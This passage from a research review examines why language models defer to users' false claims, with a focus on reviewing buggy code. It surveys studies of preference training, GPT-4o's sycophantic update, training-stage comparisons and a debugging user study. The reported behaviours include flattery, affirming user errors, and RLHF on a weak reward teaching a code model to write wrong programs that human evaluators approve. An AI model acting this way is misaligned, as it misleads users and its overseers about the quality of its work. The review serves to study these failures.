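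They then sampled several replies from another model and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N sampling. As the number of samples grew, agreement became more common on prompts where it earned a higher reward and less common on the others. This fits the theory, but the test was fairly easy to pass because they used the same reward model to sort the prompts and select the replies.

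The 30–40% figure is also uncertain. The two kinds of reply came from different instructions, so the reward models may have been responding partly to an encouraging tone. Some prompts had no wrong answer to agree with, such as one where the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. The reward models were also small, with at most 7 billion parameters.

The Claude 2 preference model had mixed effects in practice. In one test by Sharma and colleagues, which resembles the docstring request, a user asks for an analysis of a poem but names the wrong poet. The assistant fails if it repeats the error without naming the right poet. The researchers used only poems that the assistants could attribute correctly when asked. This failure became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but less common when the researchers used the same preference model to pick the best of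 up to 32 replies from an older Claude model. The effect of a reward therefore also depends on the starting model, the training prompts and the optimization method. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed too.

Language models now do some of the rating, and they can also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained separate versions of Llama 3.2 3B to favour each value or its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to favour the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for those trained to favour the opposites and 37.9% for those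 trained with a neutral judge.

That effect is small, and the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to cause it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the difference went in both directions. But the gap grew throughout training, from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3.0 at step 1,000, as it would if training gradually amplified one of the judge's preferences.

### More agreement without a reward for it

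Preference training can also increase sycophancy when the raters do not favour it. DPO rearranges the RLHF formula so that it needs no reward model. The implied reward for a reply is β times the logarithm of a ratio, plus a constant. The ratio is the trained model's probability of giving that reply divided by the starting model's. DPO adjusts the model until these implied rewards fit the choices in the data.

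*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that sycophancy more than doubled during OLMo 3's DPO stage. It also examined pairs of replies in the training data where exactly one endorsed the user's premise. That reply was the chosen one in only 10.6% of cases when the premise was false, and in 87.3% when it was true. The data therefore discouraged agreement with errors, whereas the usual explanation requires data that rewards it.

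The cause seems to be the models that wrote the replies. In about half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen reply and Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic in the researchers' test. When they trained on this half with the labels reversed, the sycophancy rate dropped to 0.6%, from 12% before DPO. Training with the original labels apparently moved OLMo 3 towards the general habits of the larger Qwen model, including some that were not visible in the replies. The test used factual questions, but if the same happens with code, a developer could not prevent it just by deleting comparisons that reward approval of buggy programs.

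Six other preference methods raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO. One of them, SimPO, doesn't use the starting model as a reference. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that SimPO also increased sycophantic failures in mathematics. The study tests models on grading solutions and on problems with contradictory conditions, where a model that just answers has accepted a false premise. GPT 5.2 at its high setting behaved sycophantically on 36% of the contradictory problems, and on 70% of those left after the researchers excluded cases where the model wasn't competent enough.

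This is closer to code than a trivia question, because a model can find the contradiction by working through the problem, much as it can find the median bug by trying a list. It is weaker evidence that people's preferences cause sycophancy, because the OLMo 3 results show that a method like SimPO can increase sycophancy even when the chosen replies rarely endorse errors.

### Programs that pass the checks people make

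In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the most relevant experiment with code. They tested whether training on a reward that resembles human judgment makes programs better or only makes them look better. The model wrote the programs itself, so there was no user's claim to agree with.

The researchers started with DeepSeek-Coder-7B, which they had trained to imitate correct solutions to problems from APPS, a set of programming challenges with an average of 34 unit tests per problem. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model, but in a pilot study they noticed that people judged programs mostly by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average. They therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, compared with 0.63 between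 the verdicts of different people.

Ten students with Python experience then judged programs written for 250 problems before and after this training. They had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and did not know which model had written it. They earned $9 for a fully confident verdict if it was correct and $1 if it was wrong.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
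| Evaluators' error rate | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs that evaluators judged correct | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs written after training, but the share of correct programs barely changed. Since the evaluators' error rate rose by about the same amount, nearly all of the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. Nine of the ten made more errors, although with so few people the increase was only just statistically significant.

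The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote, while the starting model's typically failed the first test. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests and the starting model's passed 58.3%, but only the starting model's program failed the evaluator's tests. The trained model also wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, which made mistakes harder to find by reading. The buggy median function would likewise earn the full reward if the two simplest tests both used odd-length lists.

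For comparison, the researchers trained the model with a reward for passing all of the unit tests, and had people judge its programs on 160 of the problems. More of the programs were correct this time, the share of wrong programs that people approved rose much less, and people's confidence matched their accuracy better. The harm therefore came from rewarding the model for passing the two simple tests, which didn't ensure full correctness, rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

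The study's training reward for code used no human judgments, although the study is often cited as evidence about human feedback. It shows what can happen when a reward misses the same errors that a hurried reviewer would miss. The students had testing tools, as the Codex researchers had suggested for people who judge code, but still missed almost half of the wrong programs that the model wrote after training.

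### What unit tests leave untrained

The buggy median function would fail a full set of tests and earn no reward, so training on such tests should make a model better at writing `median`. But this training doesn't necessarily make the model more likely to tell a user that an existing version is wrong.

Suppose the senior engineer asks for a docstring, and the starting model adds only the docstring 30% of the time, adds the docstring and a warning 50% of the time, and repairs the code 20% of the time. If a repair earns a reward of 1, the other replies earn 0 and β is 0.25, training raises the share of repairs to 93%. The rest is still split 3:5 between docstrings without a warning and docstrings with one. The tests give a repair the same reward whether or not the assistant tells the engineer about it. If the training task asks only for the text of the docstring, there is no code to test, and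 the model accepts the bug as often as before.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia argue that if a reward based on unit tests or a proof checker favours agreement, the check was badly specified. A set of tests can specify a program completely without covering what the assistant should tell the user.

The formula treats each prompt separately, but real training changes one network that handles them all. A model that learns to trace programs carefully might therefore warn users more often, even without being rewarded for warnings. In OLMo 3, however, sycophancy on factual questions stayed about the same during a later stage of training on automatically checked answers.

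### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The company began to withdraw it on April 28 because the model had become too sycophantic (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The updated model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that this and other changes, including ones to memory and training data, together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

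The formula shows how a new signal could have this effect even if the old one stayed the same. Suppose a warning scores 0.5 higher than acceptance on the primary reward and 0.5 lower on users' ratings. If the primary reward has 80% of the weight, the model that began at 30% acceptance ends at 11% (with β = 0.25). If the primary reward's weight drops to 40%, the model ends at 39%. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI did not publish the real weights.

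OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article about the withdrawal, reports that some testers found the model slightly "off", but users responded well in A/B tests, which compare two versions on real users. An A/B test that measures approval is unlikely to reveal a problem caused by training on approval.

The case is good evidence that a developer can make a deployed assistant more sycophantic by changing its rewards. It is weaker evidence about thumbs-up ratings in particular, because OpenAI changed several things at once and said only that each "may have played a part". OpenAI's description of the behaviour also doesn't mention code. But quick ratings have an obvious weakness for code, because a programmer who gets a neat docstring for the median function can click thumbs-up straight away and may not discover the bug until they run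 the function on a list of even length.

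## Comparisons of models before and after assistant training

If preference training teaches assistants to defer to users, a base model should defer less than the assistants built from it. Researchers have tested this since 2022 by giving both kinds of model the same questions, almost always about opinions or facts. None of these comparisons uses buggy code, so any conclusion about code review is an inference from other tasks.

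### The early disagreement

In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic showed models a short biography of a user who held some opinion, for example about the state of language research, and asked for the model's own view. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the large pretrained models in that study already agreed with the user, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. This was surprising because pretraining does not reward a model for pleasing anyone. Perez and colleagues suggested that the tendency might come from internet discussions, where people often talk to others who share their views.

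In 2023, the blogger nostalgebraist ran the questions about language research on OpenAI's models and got a different result. The base model davinci agreed with the user 54% of the time (random guessing would give 50%), and larger base models agreed no more often than smaller ones. Changing the end of the prompt to match Anthropic's raised davinci's rate only to 57%. Two of OpenAI's tuned models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, agreed more than 90% of the time in an earlier, quicker run. But text-davinci-001, which OpenAI had tuned by the same general method as text-davinci-002, agreed only 60% of the time, so the training data probably mattered as well as the method.

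Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found that Google's PaLM models agreed with the user's opinions more often as they grew larger and after instruction tuning. Among the base models, agreement rose by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters, and by a further 10.0% at 540 billion. Instruction tuning raised it at every size, by an average of 26.0% for the smallest model. The tuned models, called Flan-PaLM, had learned from example tasks and answers, so the increase did not require a preference for agreeable replies. Wei and colleagues suggest that such examples may not teach a model to distinguish a user's opinions from instructions.

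Opinion questions are a poor substitute for buggy code because they have no correct answer for a model to abandon. Wei and colleagues therefore also wrote 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest Flan-PaLM model rejected nearly all of these when nobody endorsed them. When the user claimed to be a professor of mathematics and agreed with the sum, the models tended to agree too. This resembles the case of the senior engineer who vouches for a median function that a single test would show to be wrong. However, Wei and colleagues report this test only for the tuned models, so it doesn't show whether the base models would have done the same.

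### Making base models hold a conversation

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun et al., 2025) tested base models in conversation. Its benchmark, SYCON-Bench, has a user press a point over five turns and counts the turns before the model gives in. Base models don't normally converse, so the researchers began the prompts with instructions and example dialogues.

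The user's questions assume a stereotype in one scenario and something false about the world in another. The model should challenge the stereotype or correct the false assumption. The table shows the average number of turns each model kept doing this, first for the base model and then for its tuned version.

| Model | Stereotypes | False assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.33 → 0.72 | 1.65 → 1.93 |
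| Qwen-2.5-14B | 1.41 → 1.14 | 2.12 → 2.31 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 1.77 → 1.32 | 2.15 → 2.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.53 → 0.85 | 1.59 → 1.45 |
| Llama 70B (3.1 base, 3.3 tuned) | 1.99 → 1.39 | 2.40 → 1.90 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.17 → 2.36 | 1.51 → 1.86 |

Five of the six base models resisted stereotypes for longer than their tuned versions. The results for false assumptions showed no clear trend. The Qwen and Gemma models resisted them for longer after tuning, while the Llama models accepted them sooner. The false-assumption scenario is closer to the docstring request, which also contains a false assumption.

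Even the result on stereotypes is hard to attribute to training, because half of the example dialogues in the base models' prompts showed an assistant resisting the user, and the base models could have copied that. In a third scenario, a debate, the base models tended to repeat the same reply from the second turn on. Such repetition looks like resistance whether or not the model has processed the user's objection.

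### Firm answers and strong pushes

Two studies from 2026 argue that counting changed answers mixes up how firmly the model held its answer with how strongly the user's claim pushed the model to change it. Both measure these separately using the probabilities that a model gives to each answer, which also works for a base model that can't hold a conversation.

A model's lead is the natural logarithm of a ratio, the probability it gives to its own answer divided by the probability it gives to the answer the user suggests. The push is the amount by which the user's claim reduces that lead. In an invented example, a tuned model gives "buggy" 90% and "correct" 10% for the median function, a lead of 2.2. A base model gives them 60% and 40%, a lead of 0.4. If the senior engineer's claim has a push of 1.5 on both models, the probability of "buggy" falls to 67% in the tuned model and 25% in the base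 model, so only the base model changes its verdict. A count of changed verdicts would therefore show sycophancy only in the base model, even though the claim influenced both models equally.

De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, found this pattern in 23 pairs of base and tuned models. The models chose between a true and a false answer to questions they had answered correctly without pressure. When somebody endorsed the false answer or the user offered a bribe for it, the base models switched in 23.3% of cases and the tuned models in 16.3%. The true answer's lead over the false one was much larger in the tuned models. Relative to the spread of each model's own leads, the pressure shifted the lead by about the same amount before and after tuning.

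In 17 of the 23 pairs, the tuned model was more robust against the most damaging kind of pressure. Tuning helped small models less reliably, and five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. "Tuned" here means the developer's finished model, so the comparison can't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference training.

De Marez and colleagues also varied what the user said. Across all the models, 17% of answers changed when the user was very unsure of the false answer, and 47% changed when the user was very sure. When the user claimed to be a professor but endorsed no answer, fewer than 1% changed. By analogy, "this is tested" might affect a verdict on code more than "I'm a senior engineer". The analogy isn't exact, because an engineer who pastes in a function and asks for a docstring has already implied that it works.

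### What changes at each stage

Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training) from five lines of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two of the lines, OLMo-2 and Tülu-3, have separate checkpoints after instruction tuning and after DPO. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence naming one of the options. The researchers used about 40 such sentences, including "I think the answer is B", the same claim from a professor, and the same claim from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time".

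These claims already influenced the base models, and the order of their effects was much the same as in the final versions. The researchers picked ten comparisons, such as whether a professor's claim influences the model more than the unreliable stranger's, and checked them on four sets of questions. The difference went in the same direction in the base model and its final version in 196 of 200 cases. Training made the differences between sources larger in three of the model lines (OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral) but not in those that began with Llama-3.1.

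Much of the effect in base models may come from seeing the letter, which makes a model more likely to write it, rather than from deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse B, but it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's claim. Compared with that sentence, a professor's claim or the user's own opinion added only about one unit of push in the base models, but two to four in the final OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models.

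Final models nevertheless changed their answers less often than base models when the claim came with the question, because training had made the lead of their preferred answer two to twenty times larger. Training barely improved their accuracy on three of the four question sets, and their greater firmness also makes them harder to correct when they are wrong.

The results were very different when the user objected after the model had answered. Three base models mostly kept their correct answers when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The fourth, OLMo-2, stopped replying with a letter. Every tuned checkpoint gave up its answer more often than its base model, even on questions where both started with the same lead. On the questions where they were least confident, the final models gave up more than half of their correct answers.

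The tuned checkpoints switched answers even more often when the user named an alternative. When the user replied to a correct answer with "I think the answer is B", the checkpoints switched on 61–100% of questions, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question. The final OLMo-2 model switched on all the questions it had been most confident about, while the final Qwen2.5 model switched on only about a quarter of its most confident answers.

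In a code review, the first situation is a user saying the function is tested when asking for the docstring, and the second is a user replying "No, it's fine" after the assistant reports the bug. If the results carry over to code, the user's claim would already have some influence on base models in the first case, but assistant training would account for most of the tendency to accept the claim in the second. However, Yao and colleagues tested only single-letter replies, and an assistant that has already shown that `median([1, 2, 3, 4])` returns 3 may be less likely to change its answer.

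Preference training did not consistently make models more likely to give way to a bare objection. In Tülu-3, this tendency was strongest after instruction tuning, and DPO then reduced it. In OLMo-2, it grew at every stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reported that in OLMo 3 the large increase came with DPO. The same study removed up to 60,000 of the DPO examples that a probe of the model's internal activity had linked to sycophancy. This had only a weak effect, although the same method worked well against other unwanted behaviours. If existing assistants wrote some of the example replies used in instruction tuning, the new model may also learn habits that those assistants acquired from preference training.

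### A conflicting result

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about base models. They tested models with seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggested answer, a distracting argument and worked examples with wrong answers. They counted the cases in which a model answered correctly without the cue but chose the cue's wrong answer with it.

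| Model family | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

Yao and colleagues also tested four of these families, and found that the base models changed their answers more often than the tuned ones when the claim came with the question. The two studies used different cues, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large disagreement. The way the researchers read the answers might explain it. Yao and colleagues ended every prompt with "Answer:", so that even a base model would be about to write a letter, and checked that the models did write the letter they had ranked first. Gupta and colleagues read the letter probabilities straight after the request for a single letter, when a base model may not have been about to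 answer.

The table also gives counts instead of rates. A case counts only if the model answered the plain question correctly, so a base model that did badly in this format would have had few chances to be misled. The near-zero counts are therefore weak evidence that base models ignore what users say.

A recent base model may be a poor example of a model before assistant training, because it may have learned from a good deal of assistant-written text. Qwen's developers, for example, used earlier Qwen assistants to filter their base model's pretraining data and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues say this may explain why the base model behaved like a tuned model, though they couldn't test that.

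### The parts of the model that carry the claim

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model that make it follow a user's opinion. They focused on attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier words to the word the model is processing. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them.

The researchers chose science questions that the tuned model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user stated a wrong answer. They ran each question with and without the user's opinion. Then, in the run with the opinion, they replaced the output of a single attention head with that head's output from the other run. If this moved the model back towards the correct answer, the head had been carrying the opinion's influence. Heads in the earlier layers carried the opinion, while heads in later layers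 retrieved the answer. Replacing the outputs of four early heads cut the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%.

When the analysis was repeated on the base model, seven of the ten most influential early heads and nine of the ten most influential late heads were the same as in the tuned model. The tuned model's ten strongest early heads had an average effect of 0.051 before tuning and 0.116 after, on a scale where 1 means fully restoring the original answer. The late heads' average effect hardly changed, at 0.117 before tuning and 0.118 after. Assistant training seems to have strengthened a mechanism the base model already had.

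"More than twice as strong" may overstate the change, because the researchers picked the ten heads that were strongest after tuning, and some of those would look weaker in any other model. A line fitted to all the early heads suggests an increase of about a third. The comparison also covers only questions on which both models followed the wrong answer, so it doesn't show which model followed wrong answers more often.

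The base model's test had no user in it either. Chen and colleagues thought "I believe the answer is B" would be ambiguous to a model that hadn't learned who "I" and "you" are in a chat, so they used the bare statement "The answer is B" for both models. In the base model, they found a mechanism for using an assertion in the prompt, whoever made it.

When the user only asked "Are you sure?", four of the ten most influential early attention heads in the tuned Llama model were the same as when the user stated an opinion. Some of the other six seemed to suppress the model's original answer. This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that giving way to an objection is a separate behaviour from following a claim. Chen and colleagues did not look for these heads in the base model, so it isn't known whether training created them.

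### Whether the claim has to come from the user

If approval-seeking leads a model to follow a false claim, the model should do so most often when the user makes the claim and will read the answer. Shapira and colleagues tested both conditions in October 2026 on two GPT-5.6 models (Terra and Luna) and two Claude 5 models (Opus and Sonnet). All four had already been through assistant training, and there were no base models for comparison, but the results help show what training may have strengthened.

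Credible outside sources persuaded these models more than the user's own belief did, and the user's belief persuaded them more than the same claim from an unnamed third party. When the user and a credible source endorsed different wrong answers in the same prompt, models that changed their answer followed the source more often than the user. In Yao and colleagues' much smaller models, a user who insisted had more influence than a professor. Model size may explain the difference, since their tests of larger models showed the professor gaining influence relative to the user as models grew, both before and after assistant training.

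In one comparison, Shapira and colleagues had a lookup tool return a wrong answer directly to the model. In another version, the user told the model that the tool had returned that answer. For most of the models, the user's report was nearly as persuasive as the tool's own output. A programmer who says the tests passed is making the same kind of report, and an assistant that can't see the test results may give it similar weight.

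Telling the models whether the user would see the answer made little difference. To check that the models had not ignored this instruction, the researchers asked them who would receive the reply and gave them a side task in which one choice earned points only if the user received the reply. The models correctly identified the recipient and used that information when it affected their score.

### Deference and buggy-context imitation

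These findings make deference look more like what base models do with buggy code. A base model tends to follow buggy code with more bugs, as in the Codex test, because earlier code is evidence about what comes next. "I think the answer is B" is evidence too, since people who say so are often right and the text that follows often agrees with them. Both behaviors can therefore occur without a wish to please the user.

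A base model could often imitate bugs when writing code and still be likely to call code buggy when reviewing it. A note saying that an expert wrote a file should make the model predict good code, so it might write fewer bugs when continuing the file but also be more likely to call the existing code correct. If the file instead starts with three buggy functions, the model should predict bad code, so it might write more bugs but also be more likely to call the next function buggy.

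There is also evidence that deferring to users and learning from examples in the prompt rely partly on different weights. In tuned Llama and Qwen models, which have billions of weights, Shapira and colleagues set to zero the 1,000 that contributed most to following users' false claims. The models then followed such claims less often, but they were also less influenced by experts and tools, even when these were right. They were still just as good at learning an arbitrary labelling rule from examples in the prompt, which is closer than deference to what Codex did with the three buggy functions.

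Chen and colleagues likewise checked whether their ten opinion heads were induction heads, which continue repeated patterns by copying, and found that none were. When the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, eight of the ten most influential heads stayed the same, so the heads were not just copying text.

Gupta and colleagues found a similar difference in base models. They tested whether a base model's internal activity could predict which prompts would mislead its tuned version. The activity improved predictions modestly over the question alone when the prompt included a user's suggested answer, but hardly at all when it included worked examples with wrong answers. Deferring to a user and imitating buggy context therefore seem alike in that both use the prompt as evidence for predicting what comes next, but following a claim and continuing a pattern are probably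 distinct skills. None of the three studies tested imitation of buggy code itself.

### The missing experiment with code

A direct test would show a base model, its instruction-tuned version and its preference-trained version buggy and correct versions of the same programs, with and without a user's claim that the code is correct. None of these checkpoint studies did this, although checkpoints from the separate training stages are available for OLMo and Tülu-3.

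The main difficulty is getting a verdict from a base model. Instead of a chat, it could receive a document that naturally ends with one:

```
Requirement: return the median of a list of numbers.
Code: [the median function]
Programmer's note: I'm a senior engineer and this is tested.
Is the code (A) correct or (B) buggy?
Answer:
```

Researchers would then read the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next word. Half of the prompts should swap the letters, so that any bias toward "A" cancels out. Researchers should give the tuned models both the same document as the base models and an ordinary chat version, because the format can affect which speaker influences a model's answer more. When Yao and colleagues labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant" for the OLMo-2 base model, the professor became more persuasive than the user. The neutral prompt would leave out the programmer's note. A third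 version could include the word "correct" without endorsing the code, to measure how much of the effect comes from the word alone.

The score for each program is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "buggy" to the probability of "correct". The effect of the user's claim is the drop in this score from the neutral version to the vouched version. If the drop is the same for buggy and correct programs, the claim has only made the model less likely to flag programs as buggy. A larger drop for buggy programs means the model has also become worse at telling them from correct ones.

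Some drop in the score is justified. In the earlier example, users vouched for 90% of correct programs and 60% of buggy ones, so a user's claim that the code is correct should lower the score by the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.6, or about 0.4. The table uses invented numbers to show how the average drop might look if excessive deference began at different stages of training.

| Where excessive deference begins | Base | Instruction-tuned | Preference-trained |
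|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Instruction tuning | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Preference training | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

Raw scores would not be comparable before and after assistant training, because tuned models give more extreme probabilities. De Marez and colleagues found that tuned models' leads were spread about four times as widely as base models' leads. Before comparing drops, researchers would need to use the neutral results to convert each model's scores into realistic probabilities that a program is buggy.

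The models must also be able to find the bugs. If a base model can't tell the buggy median function from the repaired one, a shift in its answers is weak evidence about whether it would abandon a correct judgment. Requiring a one-letter answer makes bugs harder to find because the model can't first work through an example such as [1, 2, 3, 4]. The experiment would need simple bugs or large models, and should report how well the models distinguish buggy code from correct code at every stage of training.

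The senior engineer asked for a docstring rather than a verdict. To get closer to that request, researchers could write two docstrings for each function, one that only describes it and one that also warns about the bug, and measure the probability each model assigns to them. The shorter docstring will usually be more probable, but that matters less if researchers compare the same two docstrings with and without the user's claim that the code is correct. They would also need to write such a pair for a correct program, to show whether the claim merely makes the model less likely to write warnings of any kind.

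Released checkpoints differ in their data as well as their training method, so a clear jump in deference after DPO wouldn't show that people's preference for agreement caused it. To test that explanation, researchers could train three copies of one instruction-tuned checkpoint on the same coding tasks. One copy would learn from comparisons that favour warnings about bugs, another from comparisons that favour approval, and a third from comparisons in which both replies treat the bug the same way. Researchers could also place three buggy functions before the program in some prompts to see whether the model's imitation of buggy code rises and falls with deference, or whether training can change one without the other.

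## Studies of people: what happens when an assistant affirms a wrong fix

When an assistant approves a programmer's wrong idea, the programmer can still discover the mistake by running the code. The harm therefore depends on what people do next, which tests of models alone can't measure. One experiment measured this in a coding task. Other studies measured how people rate agreeable assistants, or examined records of real conversations for failures.

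### Two chatbots for debugging

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 undergraduates debug two machine-learning scripts with help from a chatbot. The students had taken an introductory course or taught themselves the basics, and on average answered about three of five screening questions correctly.

One script trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to identify people with high incomes. The other trained a logistic regression, a simpler model, to identify good wines. The researchers planted four errors in each script. Both scripts ran without crashing but produced poor models.

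Each student used one chatbot for the first script and a different one for the second, with 10 to 15 minutes for each. The researchers balanced the order and the pairing of chatbots with scripts. Before each session, the students wrote down what they thought was wrong, and the researchers encouraged them to begin with those ideas.

Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A separate model, which had the solutions, read each message and gave both chatbots a list of the student's likely beliefs and misconceptions. The researchers told one chatbot to affirm the student's beliefs "even if they are flawed", and never to correct them or hint at a better answer. The other had no instructions about agreement, but the list made it correct students more than GPT-4.1 normally would.

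### One planted error and a plausible wrong fix

The wine script includes this line:

```python
model = LogisticRegression(random_state=0).fit(X_train, y_train)
```

Logistic regression gives a weight to each measurement, such as acidity. By default, the software also penalises large weights (regularization). The penalty helps prevent overfitting, where a model learns chance patterns in its training data. If the penalty is too strong, the model underfits, or misses real patterns. A higher value of the setting `C` makes the penalty weaker. The default of 1 makes the penalty too strong for this script, so the researchers' solution uses `C=100`.

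The researchers expected some students to think the model was overfitting. Suppose one writes, "I think it's overfitting, so I should add more regularization." That would mean lowering `C`, for example to 0.1, which would strengthen a penalty that is already too strong. The affirming chatbot should follow its instructions by endorsing the idea and supplying the code. The corrective one would probably explain that the model is underfitting.

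Running the script doesn't expose this mistake as quickly as the input [1, 2, 3, 4] exposes the median bug. Another planted error is that one measurement is about a million times larger than another, and the script never puts them on a common scale. A student who raises `C` before fixing the scaling won't see the benefit and could abandon the right fix.

### Effects on the code and on beliefs

The researchers scored each student's model by its F1 score, which accounts for both wrong selections and missed cases. On a scale where 0% is the original script's score and 100% is the score with all errors fixed, students averaged 49% with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the affirming one. The difference was statistically significant, and the 5% was not significantly above 0%. Results with the affirming chatbot varied so widely (a standard deviation of 63 points) that some students must have made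 their model worse.

Students also rated 12 statements about each script, half of them true, before and after using the chatbot, on a scale from −100 (sure it's false) to 100 (sure it's true). Among students who used chatbots less often in daily life, average confidence in the right answers ended about 22 points lower with the affirming chatbot. Among frequent users, the estimated gap was about 4 points. Bo and colleagues suggest that experience gives some protection, but their statistical model had no separate term for how often students used chatbots, so part of this difference may arise because frequent users learned more from both chatbots.

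The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly between the chatbots. Students became less confident in their mistaken beliefs after using the corrective chatbot, but not significantly so after using the affirming one. The researchers describe the affirming chatbot as reinforcing misconceptions, but its users did not become significantly more certain of their errors, so the clearer result is that they missed a correction.

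### What the 47.4% and 3% measure

Over-reliance took up 47.4% of the students' working time with the affirming chatbot and 3% with the corrective one. An episode counted as over-reliance if the student made a conceptually wrong change to the code on the chatbot's recommendation. The researchers divided each session into episodes, classified them, and calculated how much of the session each type occupied. The figures are therefore shares of time, although a summary diagram in the paper calls them shares of "interactions". The 47.4% does not measure what share of the chatbot's replies were wrong or what share of wrong ideas it approved.

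Students brought similar proportions of mistaken ideas to both chatbots and followed their advice about equally often, so the difference came from the advice. One student asked a misguided question about the wine script, received irrelevant code, and spent several turns trying to make it run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the student said afterwards.

Correction did not always work. Another student thought the random forest couldn't be overfitting because the data had only six features, and ignored the corrective chatbot's explanation and fix.

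One of the two people who classified the episodes had designed the experiment, and both could see how the chatbot replied, so their expectations may have influenced the over-reliance figures. The F1 scores, which don't depend on anyone's judgment, were also better for the corrective chatbot.

### What the students noticed

In interviews, 12 of the 24 students said they had noticed no difference between the chatbots. Another five mentioned differences unrelated to agreement, such as formatting or tone. These 17 students are the 71% who, according to the study, did not notice the sycophancy. The other seven noticed that one chatbot was more agreeable or offered fewer alternative ideas. Nobody had told the students that the chatbots differed, and they had used each for only about 15 minutes.

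Some students blamed themselves for the difference. One thought the session with the affirming chatbot had gone worse because they had asked uninformed questions. Students did not rate either chatbot as significantly more helpful, reliable or enjoyable than the other, although with so few students the study could have missed a moderate difference. They did rate the corrective chatbot higher for suggesting alternatives, and felt their model had improved more with it.

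One student who had over-relied on the affirming chatbot said of chatbots in general, "if I'm wrong, the [chatbot] should correct me". A user who expects this may conclude that the median function is correct if the assistant writes its docstring without a warning.

### How far the result applies to ordinary assistants

The balanced design is good evidence that the chatbots' behaviour caused the difference in performance. The study does not show how often ordinary assistants affirm mistakes, because the researchers instructed one chatbot to affirm them every time. They also asked students to state their theories, which gave that chatbot more errors to affirm than there might be in normal use.

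The size of the effect is also hard to generalize, because no student used GPT-4.1 without the extra instructions or the list of misconceptions. The 44-point gap combines the harm of affirming errors with the benefit of hints from a model that had the solutions. An ordinary assistant would probably fall between the two. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their chatbots may show an "artificially amplified" effect.

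The students also knew that their scripts contained errors, so they were more like the user who proposes the wrong repair for the median function than the senior engineer, who thinks there is nothing to repair. An engineer who isn't looking for a bug might be even less likely to notice a missing warning, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Whether people prefer the agreeable assistant

Naveed and Fain's *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (November 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth, a baseline, had no special instructions.

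Neither experiment involved code. In one, 200 people discussed policy opinions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. In the other, 198 other people wrote two emails, one about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them using the assistant's feedback. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one version.

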